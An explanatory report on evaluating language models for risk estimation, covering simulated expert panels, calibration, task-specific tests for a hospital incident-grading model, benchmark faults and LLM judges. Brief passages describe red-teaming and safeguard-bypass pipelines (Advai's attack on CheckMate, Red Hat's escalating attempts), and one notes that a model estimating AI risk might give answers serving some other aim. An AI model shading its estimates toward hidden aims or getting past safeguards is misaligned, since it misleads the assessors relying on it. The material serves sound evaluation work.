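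Lorenz and Fritz compared their panels with the same nine experts. (Fritz had also worked on the SaferAI study.) They too found good agreement on probabilities and poor agreement on counts. The baseline had 10 groups of attackers. For the most capable AI, the median human estimate was 30 groups, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude Opus 4.1's was 175. Both simulated panels listed the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so their rationales did not explain why one estimate was more than six times the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to give lower figures for such quantities than the human experts, and Claude Opus 4.1 higher ones, so no simple correction would work for both.

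A language model's agreement with human experts can depend on which experts were available. In an earlier elicitation by Murray's team, two groups of experts estimated the chance of successful malware development, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one group by only 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 differed from the same group by 12.8. GPT-5.1 must therefore have differed from the other group by at least 11.6 points.

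The models also had trouble with long horizons. Lorenz and Fritz used two simulated panels to repeat a 2019 study by Bamber and colleagues, in which experts estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For the year 2300 under strong warming, the two panels' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. For 2050 under strong warming, the models' medians were about 65 millimetres and the human experts' median was 120, although Lorenz and Fritz describe the models as close to the humans at short horizons.

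They also reran the GPT-5.1 panel with a few years of newer measurements, and its estimates fell by 11% to 28%. This shows that a simulated panel's estimates can be updated with new evidence within minutes. They do not claim the estimates moved by the right amount.

### The ransom question

One disagreement about the ransomware attack came from an ambiguous question, not from differences in knowledge of crime. According to the briefing sheet, 30% of victims pay, and their average payment is $550,000. The question was about the average ransom across all successful attacks. This could mean the average among victims who pay, which is $550,000. It could also mean the average among all victims, including those who pay nothing, which is 0.3 × $550,000, or $165,000.

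The human experts all started from $550,000. In each simulated panel, four of the five experts started from $165,000, which is arguably the more literal reading. But if a risk model multiplies by the payment rate in another step, starting from $165,000 would count the 30% twice and understate the expected ransom as $49,500.

Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer. Claude Opus 4.1's final rationales did not mention the calculation, so an assessor who had saved only those would have seen a low number and a plausible explanation. When they reworded the question to ask for the payment by victims who pay, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000. Rerunning a panel like this is cheap and quick, as the full set of ransomware questions had cost about $11 with GPT-5.1 and taken 11 minutes.

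The second round had made the problem worse in one panel. The mediator's summary said that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, and the only Claude Opus 4.1 expert that had started from the higher figure then cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because it was an outlier. The corresponding GPT-5.1 expert kept its figure and correctly suggested that the others had factored in the chance of payment. A panel can therefore converge on a wrong answer, and an outlier may be the only estimate based on a correct reading of the question.

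### What agreement among models shows

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to the same question, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

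Kauk averaged five runs for each model, which narrows the spread, but by far too little to explain the difference. Models released after early March 2026 agreed even more closely than older ones.

The models' agreement is weaker evidence than similar answers from 241 people working separately would be, because the models have learned from much of the same text, including published surveys on this question, and their developers use similar methods to refine them. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgements, and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.

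A standard formula gives an idea of how much shared errors matter. If the errors of any two estimators have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimators is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 241 models are worth about two independent estimators. Nobody knows the true correlation for this question, but as long as it is well above zero, adding more models soon stops helping.

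In Kauk's data, more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Copying an average would not obviously produce this pattern. The higher estimates may reflect a better understanding of what AI can do, or different training text. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The same problem affects the five personas in a simulated panel. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on two models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models hardly changed. In another test, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" moved the panel's averages by only 2 to 3 points. An assessor who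 wants a second opinion should therefore use a second developer's model, and should judge the uncertainty from the first-round answers, before the mediator's summary draws them together.

Jackson and colleagues raise a further concern about using language models to estimate risks from AI itself. The estimator is then the same kind of system as the one being assessed and could share its blind spots. A more capable model could also give answers that serve some other aim. They do not think this rules out simulated experts, because human experts are scarce, but they want people to check the results against outside evidence, such as controlled trials that measure how much a model helps novices with one step of an attack. These trials can test a single number in a risk model even if nobody can test the overall estimate.

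Disagreement among models is easier to interpret than agreement. If two models give 27 and 175 for the same count, at least one of them is badly wrong, and the assessor knows that this count needs a human expert.

### Risk scores for individual people

Hospitals, banks and insurers often want the probability of an individual outcome, such as the chance that a particular patient will develop sepsis. These outcomes are usually recorded, so an organisation can measure how good a model's estimates are. It needs to measure both ranking and calibration. Ranking is good if people who turn out to have the condition received higher scores than those who don't. Calibration is good if the scores match how often the condition occurs, so that about 30% of the people who received a score of 30% have it.

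A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a random person with the condition has a higher score than a random person without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. To measure calibration, testers group people with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share who have the condition. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 70 of 100 people with a score of 90% have the condition, as do 30 of 300 people with a score of 10%. The gaps are 20 and 0 percentage points, so the calibration error is 5 percentage points, or 0.05.

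A model can be well calibrated without distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones. If 25% of all patients have a condition, a model that gives everyone a score of 25% is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat first.

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner introduced a test called folktexts that measures both (*Evaluating language models as risk scores*, 2024). They gave 17 language models ten facts about a person from American census data, such as age and place of birth, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Nobody could be sure from those facts, so a good model should often give a middling probability. In the multiple-choice version, they read off the probabilities the model assigned to the answers A and B. In the other version, they asked the model to write the probability as a number. The table shows three of the chat models next to XGBoost,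 a conventional statistical method trained on 1.5 million census records.

| Model | Calibration error, multiple choice | Calibration error, written number | AUC, multiple choice | AUC, written number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | – | 0.90 | – |

The language models ranked people well without any labelled examples, but their multiple-choice probabilities were far too confident. Cruz and colleagues traced this to the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, which pushed the probabilities towards 0 or 1 however uncertain the outcome was. Asking for the probability as a written number improved calibration for most chat models but made their rankings slightly worse. No model was the best calibrated on all five prediction tasks.

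A good average can also hide errors for particular groups. Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores 0.17 lower on average than it gave Asian people with the same real chance of a high income. A hospital using a score with this bias would give one group of patients less attention than another group at equal risk.

These models are now old, but later studies have found similar problems. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), GPT-4o's raw probabilities for the race of voters in Florida had a calibration error of 0.16. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated whether a learner would get the next step of a problem right. It was too optimistic by 33 points on average, and by 47 points when given more information about the learner. Its answers to repeated questions were fairly consistent (correlation of about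 0.77), so a tester who checked only for consistency would have found little wrong.

Whether models overestimate or underestimate risk varies from task to task. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* tested 11 models on patients' risk of heart disease, and ten of them underestimated it more often than they overestimated it. The models had extracted the risk factors from the patients' notes almost perfectly, so a hospital would do better to have the model extract them and an ordinary program calculate the score, as with the car industry's lookup table. By contrast, the model in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* was cautious when predicting a complication of brain haemorrhage. It wrongly classed fewer patients as low-risk than intensive care specialists did, but only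 because it rarely classed anyone as low-risk. The prompt can also affect the estimate. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, predictions of death in intensive care varied substantially from one prompt to another.

Translating a probability into words can introduce another error. Most of the models tested in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) did so consistently but inaccurately. GPT-5.4 was very good at describing how likely an event was, with a calibration score of 0.96, but no model scored above 0.40 at describing how uncertain an estimate was. The hospital group should show its managers the number and the range as well as any description in words.

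### Correcting the numbers

An organisation that has recorded outcomes can recalibrate a model's probabilities without changing the model. Suppose the hospital group's model gave 200 past incidents a 90% chance of leading to a formal complaint, and 100 of them led to one. The group can then treat a future 90% as 50%. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, language models' raw probabilities for sepsis, stomach cancer and leukaemia clustered near 0 and 1. After recalibration, their overall error was comparable to that of the best conventional models. However, one common recalibration method squeezed the probabilities into such a narrow band that, for two of the three diseases, they became less useful than the raw ones for deciding whom to treat.

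Assessors can correct a model's ranges in much the same way. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) uses conformal prediction, in which the assessor checks how far the true values fell outside the model's ranges on known cases. The assessor then widens new ranges by the amount that would have covered, say, 90% of those values. This works only if the new cases resemble the known ones.

As real data accumulate, they soon become more informative than a model's estimate. *OpenEstimate* (2025) found that the estimates of six leading models were about as informative as five observations. If that held for the hospital group and it had 45 comparable cases, the model's estimate should get about a tenth of the weight in a combined figure. Newer models' estimates may be more informative than that, but the group would have to test them on quantities it already knows to find out.

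The group has no such cases for the ransomware attack, so it can't recalibrate the estimates, but it can still check whether its decision depends on the exact expected loss. Suppose better backups would halve that loss. At £30,000 a year, they would be worth buying even if the expected loss were £72,000, the bottom of the simulated range. At £150,000 a year, they would be worth buying only if it were above £300,000. The simulated average is £313,000, so a small error in any of the three estimates could reverse the decision, and the group would have good reason to pay for a few hours of a human expert's time.

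## Building a test for the specific task

Experienced investigators can read an incident report and agree on how serious it is, so the hospital group can test its model on the work the model will do. It couldn't test estimates of the probability of a ransomware attack in the same way, because nobody can look up the true figure. If the group has measured how often the model is wrong on reports like its own, it doesn't need to understand why the model behaves as it does. However, serious incidents are rare, so a test of ordinary size reveals very little about the errors that matter most.

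### From the use statement to a list of failures

Testers have to decide what counts as a failure before they choose reports. For most entries in the use statement, they can identify at least one possible failure and a kind of report that would expose it.

| Entry in the use statement | Failure | Reports that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A serious incident gets a lower grade | Past incidents that investigators judged serious |
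| Permitted inputs | The model grades a report it should refer to a person | Maternity reports filed under the wrong ward |
| Output format | The quotation does not support the grade, or the summary contains an invented detail | Ordinary reports |
| Decision that follows | Investigators rush to a minor incident | Minor incidents that sound alarming |
| Foreseeable misuse | The summary contains treatment advice | Reports with a request for advice added |
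| Do not use for | The model grades a death | Reports that mention the death only in the last line |

A standard list of risks can fill gaps in a table like this. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, covers five: inaccurate or invented answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts designed to override an application's safeguards. The table above doesn't include bias, which the group could test for by changing one detail of a report, such as the patient's nationality, and checking whether the grade changes.

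A summary is harder to score than a grade. IMDA suggests splitting the summary into separate claims and calculating its precision, the share of the model's claims that are correct, and its completeness, the share of the expected claims that the model included. A good summary of the pump incident would contain five facts: the wrong rate, the tenfold error, the twenty minutes, the drowsiness and the recovery. If the model's summary includes three of these and an invented second dose, its precision is 75% (three of four claims) and its completeness is 60% (three of five).

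### Choosing the reports

The test should start with a random sample of real reports from a whole year, with their spelling mistakes and abbreviations left in. IMDA advises that test cases closely resemble what the application will receive, so a tool for medical notes should be tested on real notes rather than multiple-choice questions.

The group should then add difficult cases that a random sample might miss, such as a report that describes two incidents or one that is alarming because of what it leaves out. If there are too few real examples, staff can write some or have a language model produce variations on real ones. The group should report the scores on these cases separately, because they do not show how the model performs on typical cases.

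In one of IMDA's case studies, the testing company Advai tried to manipulate CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks suspicious messages for scams and false claims. Advai first used several hundred prompts from public test sets, then 386 that people had written for this test, using tricks such as doctored content. The public sets gave a quick first impression, but the testers needed the purpose-made prompts to find weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

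### Why ten serious reports are too few

Suppose the group takes a random sample of 500 reports. About 2% of reports deserve the top grade, so the sample contains about ten of them, and the model gives all ten the top grade. A model that misses one in five of these reports would still catch all ten about 11% of the time.

If a model misses a share p of serious reports, and each miss is independent of the others, its chance of catching all n serious reports in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers take as their upper limit the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

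(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 10, p is 26%, so the group can be 95% confident only that the model misses no more than 26% of serious reports, or 104 a year. The true rate may be much lower.

For larger tests, the limit is roughly 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. The limit falls to 1%, or four missed reports a year, only if the model catches every serious report in a test of about 300.

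A random sample would have to contain 15,000 reports to include 300 serious ones, and experts would have to grade them all. Oversampling serious reports reduces the number to grade to 800. The group can take 300 serious reports from its records, about nine months' worth, and add a random sample of 500 others to measure false alarms.

Oversampling distorts any figure that combines the two kinds of report. Suppose the model catches all 300 serious reports and wrongly gives the top grade to 10 of the 500 others. In the test, 97% of its top grades (300 of 310) are right. But a normal year has 400 serious reports and 19,600 others, so the same error rates would produce 400 correct top grades and 392 wrong ones, and about half of the urgent investigations would be unnecessary. The group should therefore measure the error rate for each kind of report separately and apply it to the number of reports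 of that kind in a normal year.

Finding 300 serious reports is also hard, because the records contain the grades that staff gave at the time, and a search for top grades will miss serious incidents that staff underrated. The model may well underrate the same incidents. If staff underrated 40 serious incidents a year, a random sample of 500 lower-graded reports would contain only about one. The group would do better to look for underrated incidents in patients' complaints, legal claims and later investigations.

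IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, and more where the risk is higher. By the same arithmetic, if a model passes all 50 prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as 6%, and if it passes all 200, as high as 1.5%. Tests of these sizes are good enough for finding common faults. Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that IMDA states. A test with 10,000 prompts would include such a failure only 63% of the time.

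### Reference answers and something to beat

Two investigators should grade each report independently, without seeing the model's grade or the original one, and a third should settle their disagreements. The rate of disagreement is worth recording, because the higher it is, the less a small difference between two models means. If the three can't agree, the right answer is probably "refer to a person".

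A model's score also needs a comparison. The best one for the hospital group is current practice, measured by how many of the same reports staff graded correctly at the time. If the group had picked its serious reports by searching for those staff had given the top grade, staff would appear to have caught every one, and no model could do better.

The group should also try a simple rule, such as giving the top grade to any report that mentions intensive care, a cardiac arrest or a tenfold dose. In the SAFARI test of car hazards, a few rules did better than some leading language models. If a rule does nearly as well as the model on incident reports, the group may prefer the rule because its errors are much easier to predict.

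### A pass mark fixed in advance

IMDA recommends setting the pass mark before the test, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the result. The mark may change afterwards, but only for documented reasons, such as a later check that would catch the errors. For some kinds of failure, the limit should be zero. For the hospital group, a single test failure graded as a death should be enough to stop the launch.

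For other failures, the pass mark has to allow for chance. Suppose the group requires 95% sensitivity for the top grade, which means missing no more than 5% of serious reports. In each test in the table, a model with a true miss rate of 5% has at most a 5% chance of passing. The last column gives the chance of passing for a model with a true miss rate of 2%.

| Serious reports in the test | Misses allowed | Chance that a model with a 2% miss rate passes |
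|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% |
| 286 | 8 | 88% |

All four tests protect patients about equally well, but the smallest would reject the better model 70% of the time. The group might then adjust the prompt and test again until the model passed by luck, which would remove the protection. A larger test takes more of the experts' time but makes this less tempting.

Singapore's government agencies can test their chatbots with Litmus (unrelated to IBM's LITMUS). It sends 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of the responses to be safe, so up to 80 can be unsafe. But even one failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialist advice, requires an investigation. The hospital group should likewise read every report its model got wrong, even if the model passes, because eight misses involving the same type of pump are more worrying than eight unrelated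 ones.

### Repeated runs and the margin of error

The same report can receive different grades on different runs, so the group should run its test several times. But ten runs on 30 reports are less useful than one run on 300 reports.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the items in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar items. The second is more uncertain because the tester could have drawn other items, so two models may differ significantly on the test items but not on the population. The hospital group cares about accuracy on the population, since it already knows how serious the reports in its test are.

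The 95% margin of error for n reports, with k runs on each, is approximately

1.96 × √((B + W/k) / n)

where B measures how much accuracy differs between reports and W how much the result for a single report varies from run to run. If a model is right 80% of the time, B and W add up to 0.16. Suppose they are 0.08 each. One run on 300 reports gives a margin of 4.5 percentage points, and five runs reduce it to 3.5. No number of runs would bring it below 3.2, but one run on 1,500 reports would bring it down to 2.0. Repeated runs are still good value because they need no new reference answers.

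### What ready-made tools test

All this takes months of expert time, so a ready-made tool is appealing. RiskRubric takes the least effort to use. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes it as a report card that grades each model from A to F. According to the *RiskRubric Overview* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025), the alliance, an industry body, made it with three companies. The grade combines six ratings, for transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. At launch, each model was tested with more than 1,000 prompts for reliability and more than 200 hostile ones. In June 2026 the makers published the *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), which covers AI agents as well as models, and announced a second version for later in the year.

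According to Sima, the grades let buyers choose a model without running costly tests of their own. Relying on the grades is reasonable for drawing up a shortlist, and the hospital group would want to see the privacy rating before sending patients' data to a model. However, the transparency and reputation ratings don't measure how a model answers, and the reliability rating measures how much its answers vary, so a model that gave a serious incident the same wrong grade every time would score well on reliability. A model with an A could therefore have almost any miss rate on incident reports.

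Aymara, a start-up, sells software that comes closer to a task-specific test. The user writes a policy in ordinary language, and the software generates prompts designed to make a model break it. An LLM judge then marks each response as safe or unsafe. The company's own study, *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025), used ten policies with 25 prompts each. The models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. Across all the models, 95.7% of responses complied with the policy on misinformation, but only 24.3% complied with the one on privacy and impersonation. Contreras suggests that developers may regard imitating a public figure as satire, so this low score may partly reflect a disagreement about the rules. An organisation with its own rules therefore has a reason to test models against them.

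Twelve models scored 100% on at least one policy, but with only 22 to 25 prompts, a perfect score is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 11% to 13%. Contreras found no significant difference between any two models and attributed this to the small sample, but the method of analysis was probably a bigger problem. It treated each model's ten policy scores as ten data points, so the large differences between policies hid the differences between models. Over all the prompts in the final analysis, the 34-point gap between the best and worst models is about eight times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The top six models are within three points of each other, a difference that chance could easily explain.

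Contreras removed 24 of the 250 prompts because the judge had marked responses to them inconsistently. One came from a user who had found a lump and wanted a diagnosis. Removing such prompts makes the scores more consistent, but a hospital would want to keep the one about the lump and have a doctor decide what a good answer is. One human rater checked 226 of the judge's marks and agreed with 93% of them.

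Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes a similar pipeline, organised by type of harm. One model writes varied prompts for each of eight categories, such as fraud and self-harm. The pipeline sends them to the model under test, and a judge model classifies the responses. In a second phase, the pipeline makes increasingly forceful attempts to get past the tested model's safeguards, using only the prompts that model has refused so far. The main result is the share of prompts that produced harmful content at any stage. Red Hat offers the tool as a preview and does not recommend it for production use.

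Users can add their own categories, so the hospital group could describe requests for treatment advice and have the pipeline generate them. But the main score counts only harmful compliance as a failure, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly. The pipeline also counts an error code from the model as a refusal, so an overloaded server could make a model look safer than it is. The pipeline does not measure whether the model underrates serious incidents, which is the error the group fears most.

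### Government guidance

IMDA drew its advice partly from a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications. It recommends public benchmarks for undesirable content and hostile prompts, and others for factual accuracy are in development. It recommends none for biased decisions or data leaks because these depend too much on the application. The tests are gradually becoming available in free software called Moonshot. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows the software grading an application from A to E, which is convenient but has some of the same drawbacks as RiskRubric's letter grades.

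Other guidance is mostly for people who run existing tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on how to choose, run and report them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, builds on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's document explicitly leaves out how to build a new test and how to interpret the results, both of which the hospital group needs to know. It warns that automated grading can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can score easily. The group could make this mistake by testing the grades thoroughly and hardly looking at the summaries.

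A newer NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The public could comment until 6 October. The risk consultant Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, welcomes the absence of a fixed list of tests but expects organisations to turn the method into a checklist. Marks would ask what an evaluation left out before relying on its results, and a hospital could usefully ask a supplier the same question.

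### How benchmarks mislead

An organisation that uses a public benchmark inherits its faults. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, applied risk assessment to benchmarks themselves. They read the documentation of 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone deciding whether to use a model, along with 196 countermeasures. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, multiplies the severity of each fault by its likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for the risk its countermeasures remove. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1. Restricting access cuts the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk from 0.8 to 0.24, which earns 0.56 points.

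Each benchmark is scored from 0 to 100 on five qualities. Most scored very low on longevity, which measures how well a benchmark stays useful over time. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, scored 86 for consistency but 4 for longevity. Researchers usually publish their questions so that others can repeat their work, but developers can then train on those questions, deliberately or not. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has started a programme that keeps its test data hidden from developers, though it will initially cover models that handle images as well as text.

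Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks also had no safeguard against defining the task too broadly to cover it properly. The hospital group avoids this fault by testing one narrow task, but it could easily make other mistakes on the list. If it keeps adjusting its prompt until the model does well on the same 800 reports, the score will stop being a fair estimate, just as if a developer had trained the model on them. The group should adjust the prompt on one set of reports and reserve another for the final test. Test cases written by a language model may also favour some models over others.

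BenchRisk's scores are rough. The severities are expert judgements, and when five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 countermeasures. AILuminate, which came first by a wide margin, shares an author with BenchRisk. The list of faults is more useful than the ranking, because a tester can work through the faults one at a time.

### What a task test cannot show

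A clean result covers only the failures that the testers looked for. All 800 of the model's summaries could blame the nurse who filed the report, and the model would still pass if nobody had listed this as a failure. IMDA recommends adding open-ended red teaming, in which people work without a fixed script to try to make a system misbehave. This can uncover unlisted faults, but it doesn't estimate how common they are.

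The test also covers only grading and summarising, so the group would need a separate test before using the model for other jobs, such as board papers.

Finally, the limit of 3/n holds only if future reports resemble those in the test. In a pilot, NIST (2025) tested three applications with a few fixed prompts, with people trying to break the applications, and with people using them normally. Annotators' judgements of the responses produced a risk score from 0 to 10. A travel planner scored 0.72 with the fixed prompts and 3.06 in normal use, while a meal planner scored 6.30 and 3.56. A few fixed prompts can therefore make an application look safer or riskier than it is. Real past reports are much better than fixed prompts, and replaying recent ones through a new model can show how it handles current inputs. But the nurses who wrote those reports expected a colleague to read them, and they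 may write differently once they know that a model decides which reports are urgent.

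## Using a language model as a judge, and measuring its errors

An ordinary program can mark the hospital model's severity grades by comparing each one with the investigators' answer. The two-sentence summaries are harder to mark, since a good summary of the pump incident could be written in thousands of ways. Investigators would need 1,000 hours to read a year's 20,000 summaries at three minutes each. Testers therefore often use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads each report with its summary and gives a verdict. The judge also makes errors, which the group has to measure before it can interpret the verdicts.

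### The parts of a judge

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) counts each combination of a model and a prompt as a separate judge, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. The prompt contains a rubric, which sets out the criteria for the verdict. The hospital group's rubric might require a fail for any summary that leaves out a fact an investigator would need to decide how urgently to act. The prompt also sets the output scale, such as pass/fail or a score from 0 to 10. Pass/fail is easier to compare with people's verdicts, because a score needs a cut-off.

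Some judges also receive a reference answer written by a person, which helps only if the reference is right. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 reference notes from two public collections of doctor-patient conversations. Every note differed from its conversation in at least one important way, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 differences per note. A judge that relied on these notes would mark some correct statements wrong. The hospital group's judge should compare each summary with the incident report itself.

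### Comparing the judge with people

To validate a judge, two investigators independently mark a sample of summaries, as they did with the severity grades, and the group first checks how often they agree. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that a tool had found in AI-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful. When experts differ this much, the rubric probably needs to be clearer before anyone tests a judge against it.

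The raw share of verdicts on which judge and humans agree is misleading in the same way as accuracy, because a judge that passes everything scores well when most summaries are acceptable. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If 95% of summaries are acceptable and the judge passes everything, pₒ and pₑ are both 95%, so kappa is 0. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on a popular set of paired chatbot answers and found that raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which they excluded from raw agreement but apparently included in kappa. With two equally common answers, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, well above the 0.51 or less that they report.

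Sensitivity and specificity are more useful to the hospital group because they measure the two kinds of error separately. Here, sensitivity is the share of bad summaries that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable ones that it passes. Judges differ in which error they tend to make. In *UDHRBench* (2026), three of four judges missed human rights violations more often than they raised false alarms, and the fourth did the opposite. One of the three also gave no verdict on many of the violations because its safety filter blocked them.

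Biskupski and Kleber compared the verdicts of an unusually large number of judges with human labels. They began with 37 models and five prompts, and used 534 items from eight tasks, such as recognising harmful advice or leaked personal information. They excluded seven models that could not reliably give a verdict in the required format, and another 18 that were too inaccurate or too slow, or had content filters that blocked the test material. The best judge was GPT-4o when prompted to reason step by step, with an F1 score of 0.96. Every judge that reached the last round gave stable verdicts, with at least 95.5% agreement across five runs.

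Two proposed improvements failed when tested. Nearly all the judges did worse when they reviewed and corrected their own first verdicts. Models specially trained for judging or filtering did worse on average than a small general-purpose model.

The F1 score of 0.96 is encouraging for simple tasks, but one person wrote all the labels, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The test sets also contained about as many bad items as good ones. On such a set, a judge that correctly classifies about 96% of the bad items and 96% of the good ones scores 0.96. If only one item in a thousand were bad, the same judge would score about 0.05, because most of its flags would be false alarms.

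### Planting errors on purpose

Bad summaries, like serious incidents, may be too rare for a random sample to contain enough of them to measure sensitivity. The group can get more by adding errors to good summaries.

Dejl and Pearson (2026), in *EvalSense*, describe a free tool from NHS England that automates this. They tried it on clinical notes based on 120 doctor-patient conversations. A language model rewrote the notes in three ways: with the same meaning, with minor changes of content, and with a significantly different meaning. A good scoring method should give lower scores as the content changes more. The best LLM judge's scores had a correlation of 0.999 with the expected order, compared with 0.049 for ROUGE-2, an older method that counts the word pairs a note shares with a reference.

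Putting three versions of a note in order is much easier than noticing one missing fact. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs on 500 pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for a single error. They measured how often each design scored the flawed note lower, counting ties as half. The designs did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. They suggest that omissions are harder to detect because they leave no text for the judge to check.

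Rewording the prompt, combining eight verdicts and having a program optimise the prompt did not make any of the eight designs usable on single notes. Splitting the task helped. When the judge first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note, it flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt with the same instructions flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions, but also 6.2% of the complete ones. Most of the tests ran with the models' reasoning turned off to save money, so a judge with a larger budget might do better.

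Even the improved judges missed most omissions. *OmitEHR* also found that a general LLM judge did poorly at this task. The two clinicians both confirmed only 17 of its 250 suggestions, compared with 71 of the specialised tool's. People are not very good at it either. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions planted in draft messages to patients.

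Planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones. When Fox and colleagues used their judges on notes from commercial products, none of the cut-offs they had set on the planted errors carried over. The hospital group should therefore add every real omission it finds to its test set.

### Wording, order, length and model family

Small changes to a judge's prompt can shift its verdicts without improving them. Fox and colleagues added a completeness check to a judge's prompt and tested it on medical texts in which the only errors were wrong statements. The judge then flagged 96.8% of the faulty texts, up from 87.8%, but also 72.9% of the correct ones, up from 52.8%. It had become stricter but no better at telling faulty texts from correct ones. Anyone who rewords a judge's prompt should measure both sensitivity and specificity again.

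Order matters when a judge compares two answers, as it would if the hospital group were choosing between two models. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the first answer almost exactly half the time, while Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from half. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points away, even though it gave almost the same verdicts on repeated tests. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and call it a tie if the winner changes. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used this method with four families of open models, and the winner changed in 55.4% of comparisons. They point out that the method cancels the effect of order but also discards any real preference the judge had in those cases.

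The evidence on whether judges prefer longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. Since a longer answer is sometimes better, *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures how much more often a judge chooses the longer answer than people do. The hospital group could add a harmless sentence to 50 good summaries and see how many verdicts change.

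A judge may also favour text from its own model family. This is hard to measure because the family may simply write better answers. Awuni and colleagues controlled for this by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers. Qwen's answers, for example, won 62.0% of the time with a Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other judges. Judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own outputs, nine were biased against them and three were close to neutral.

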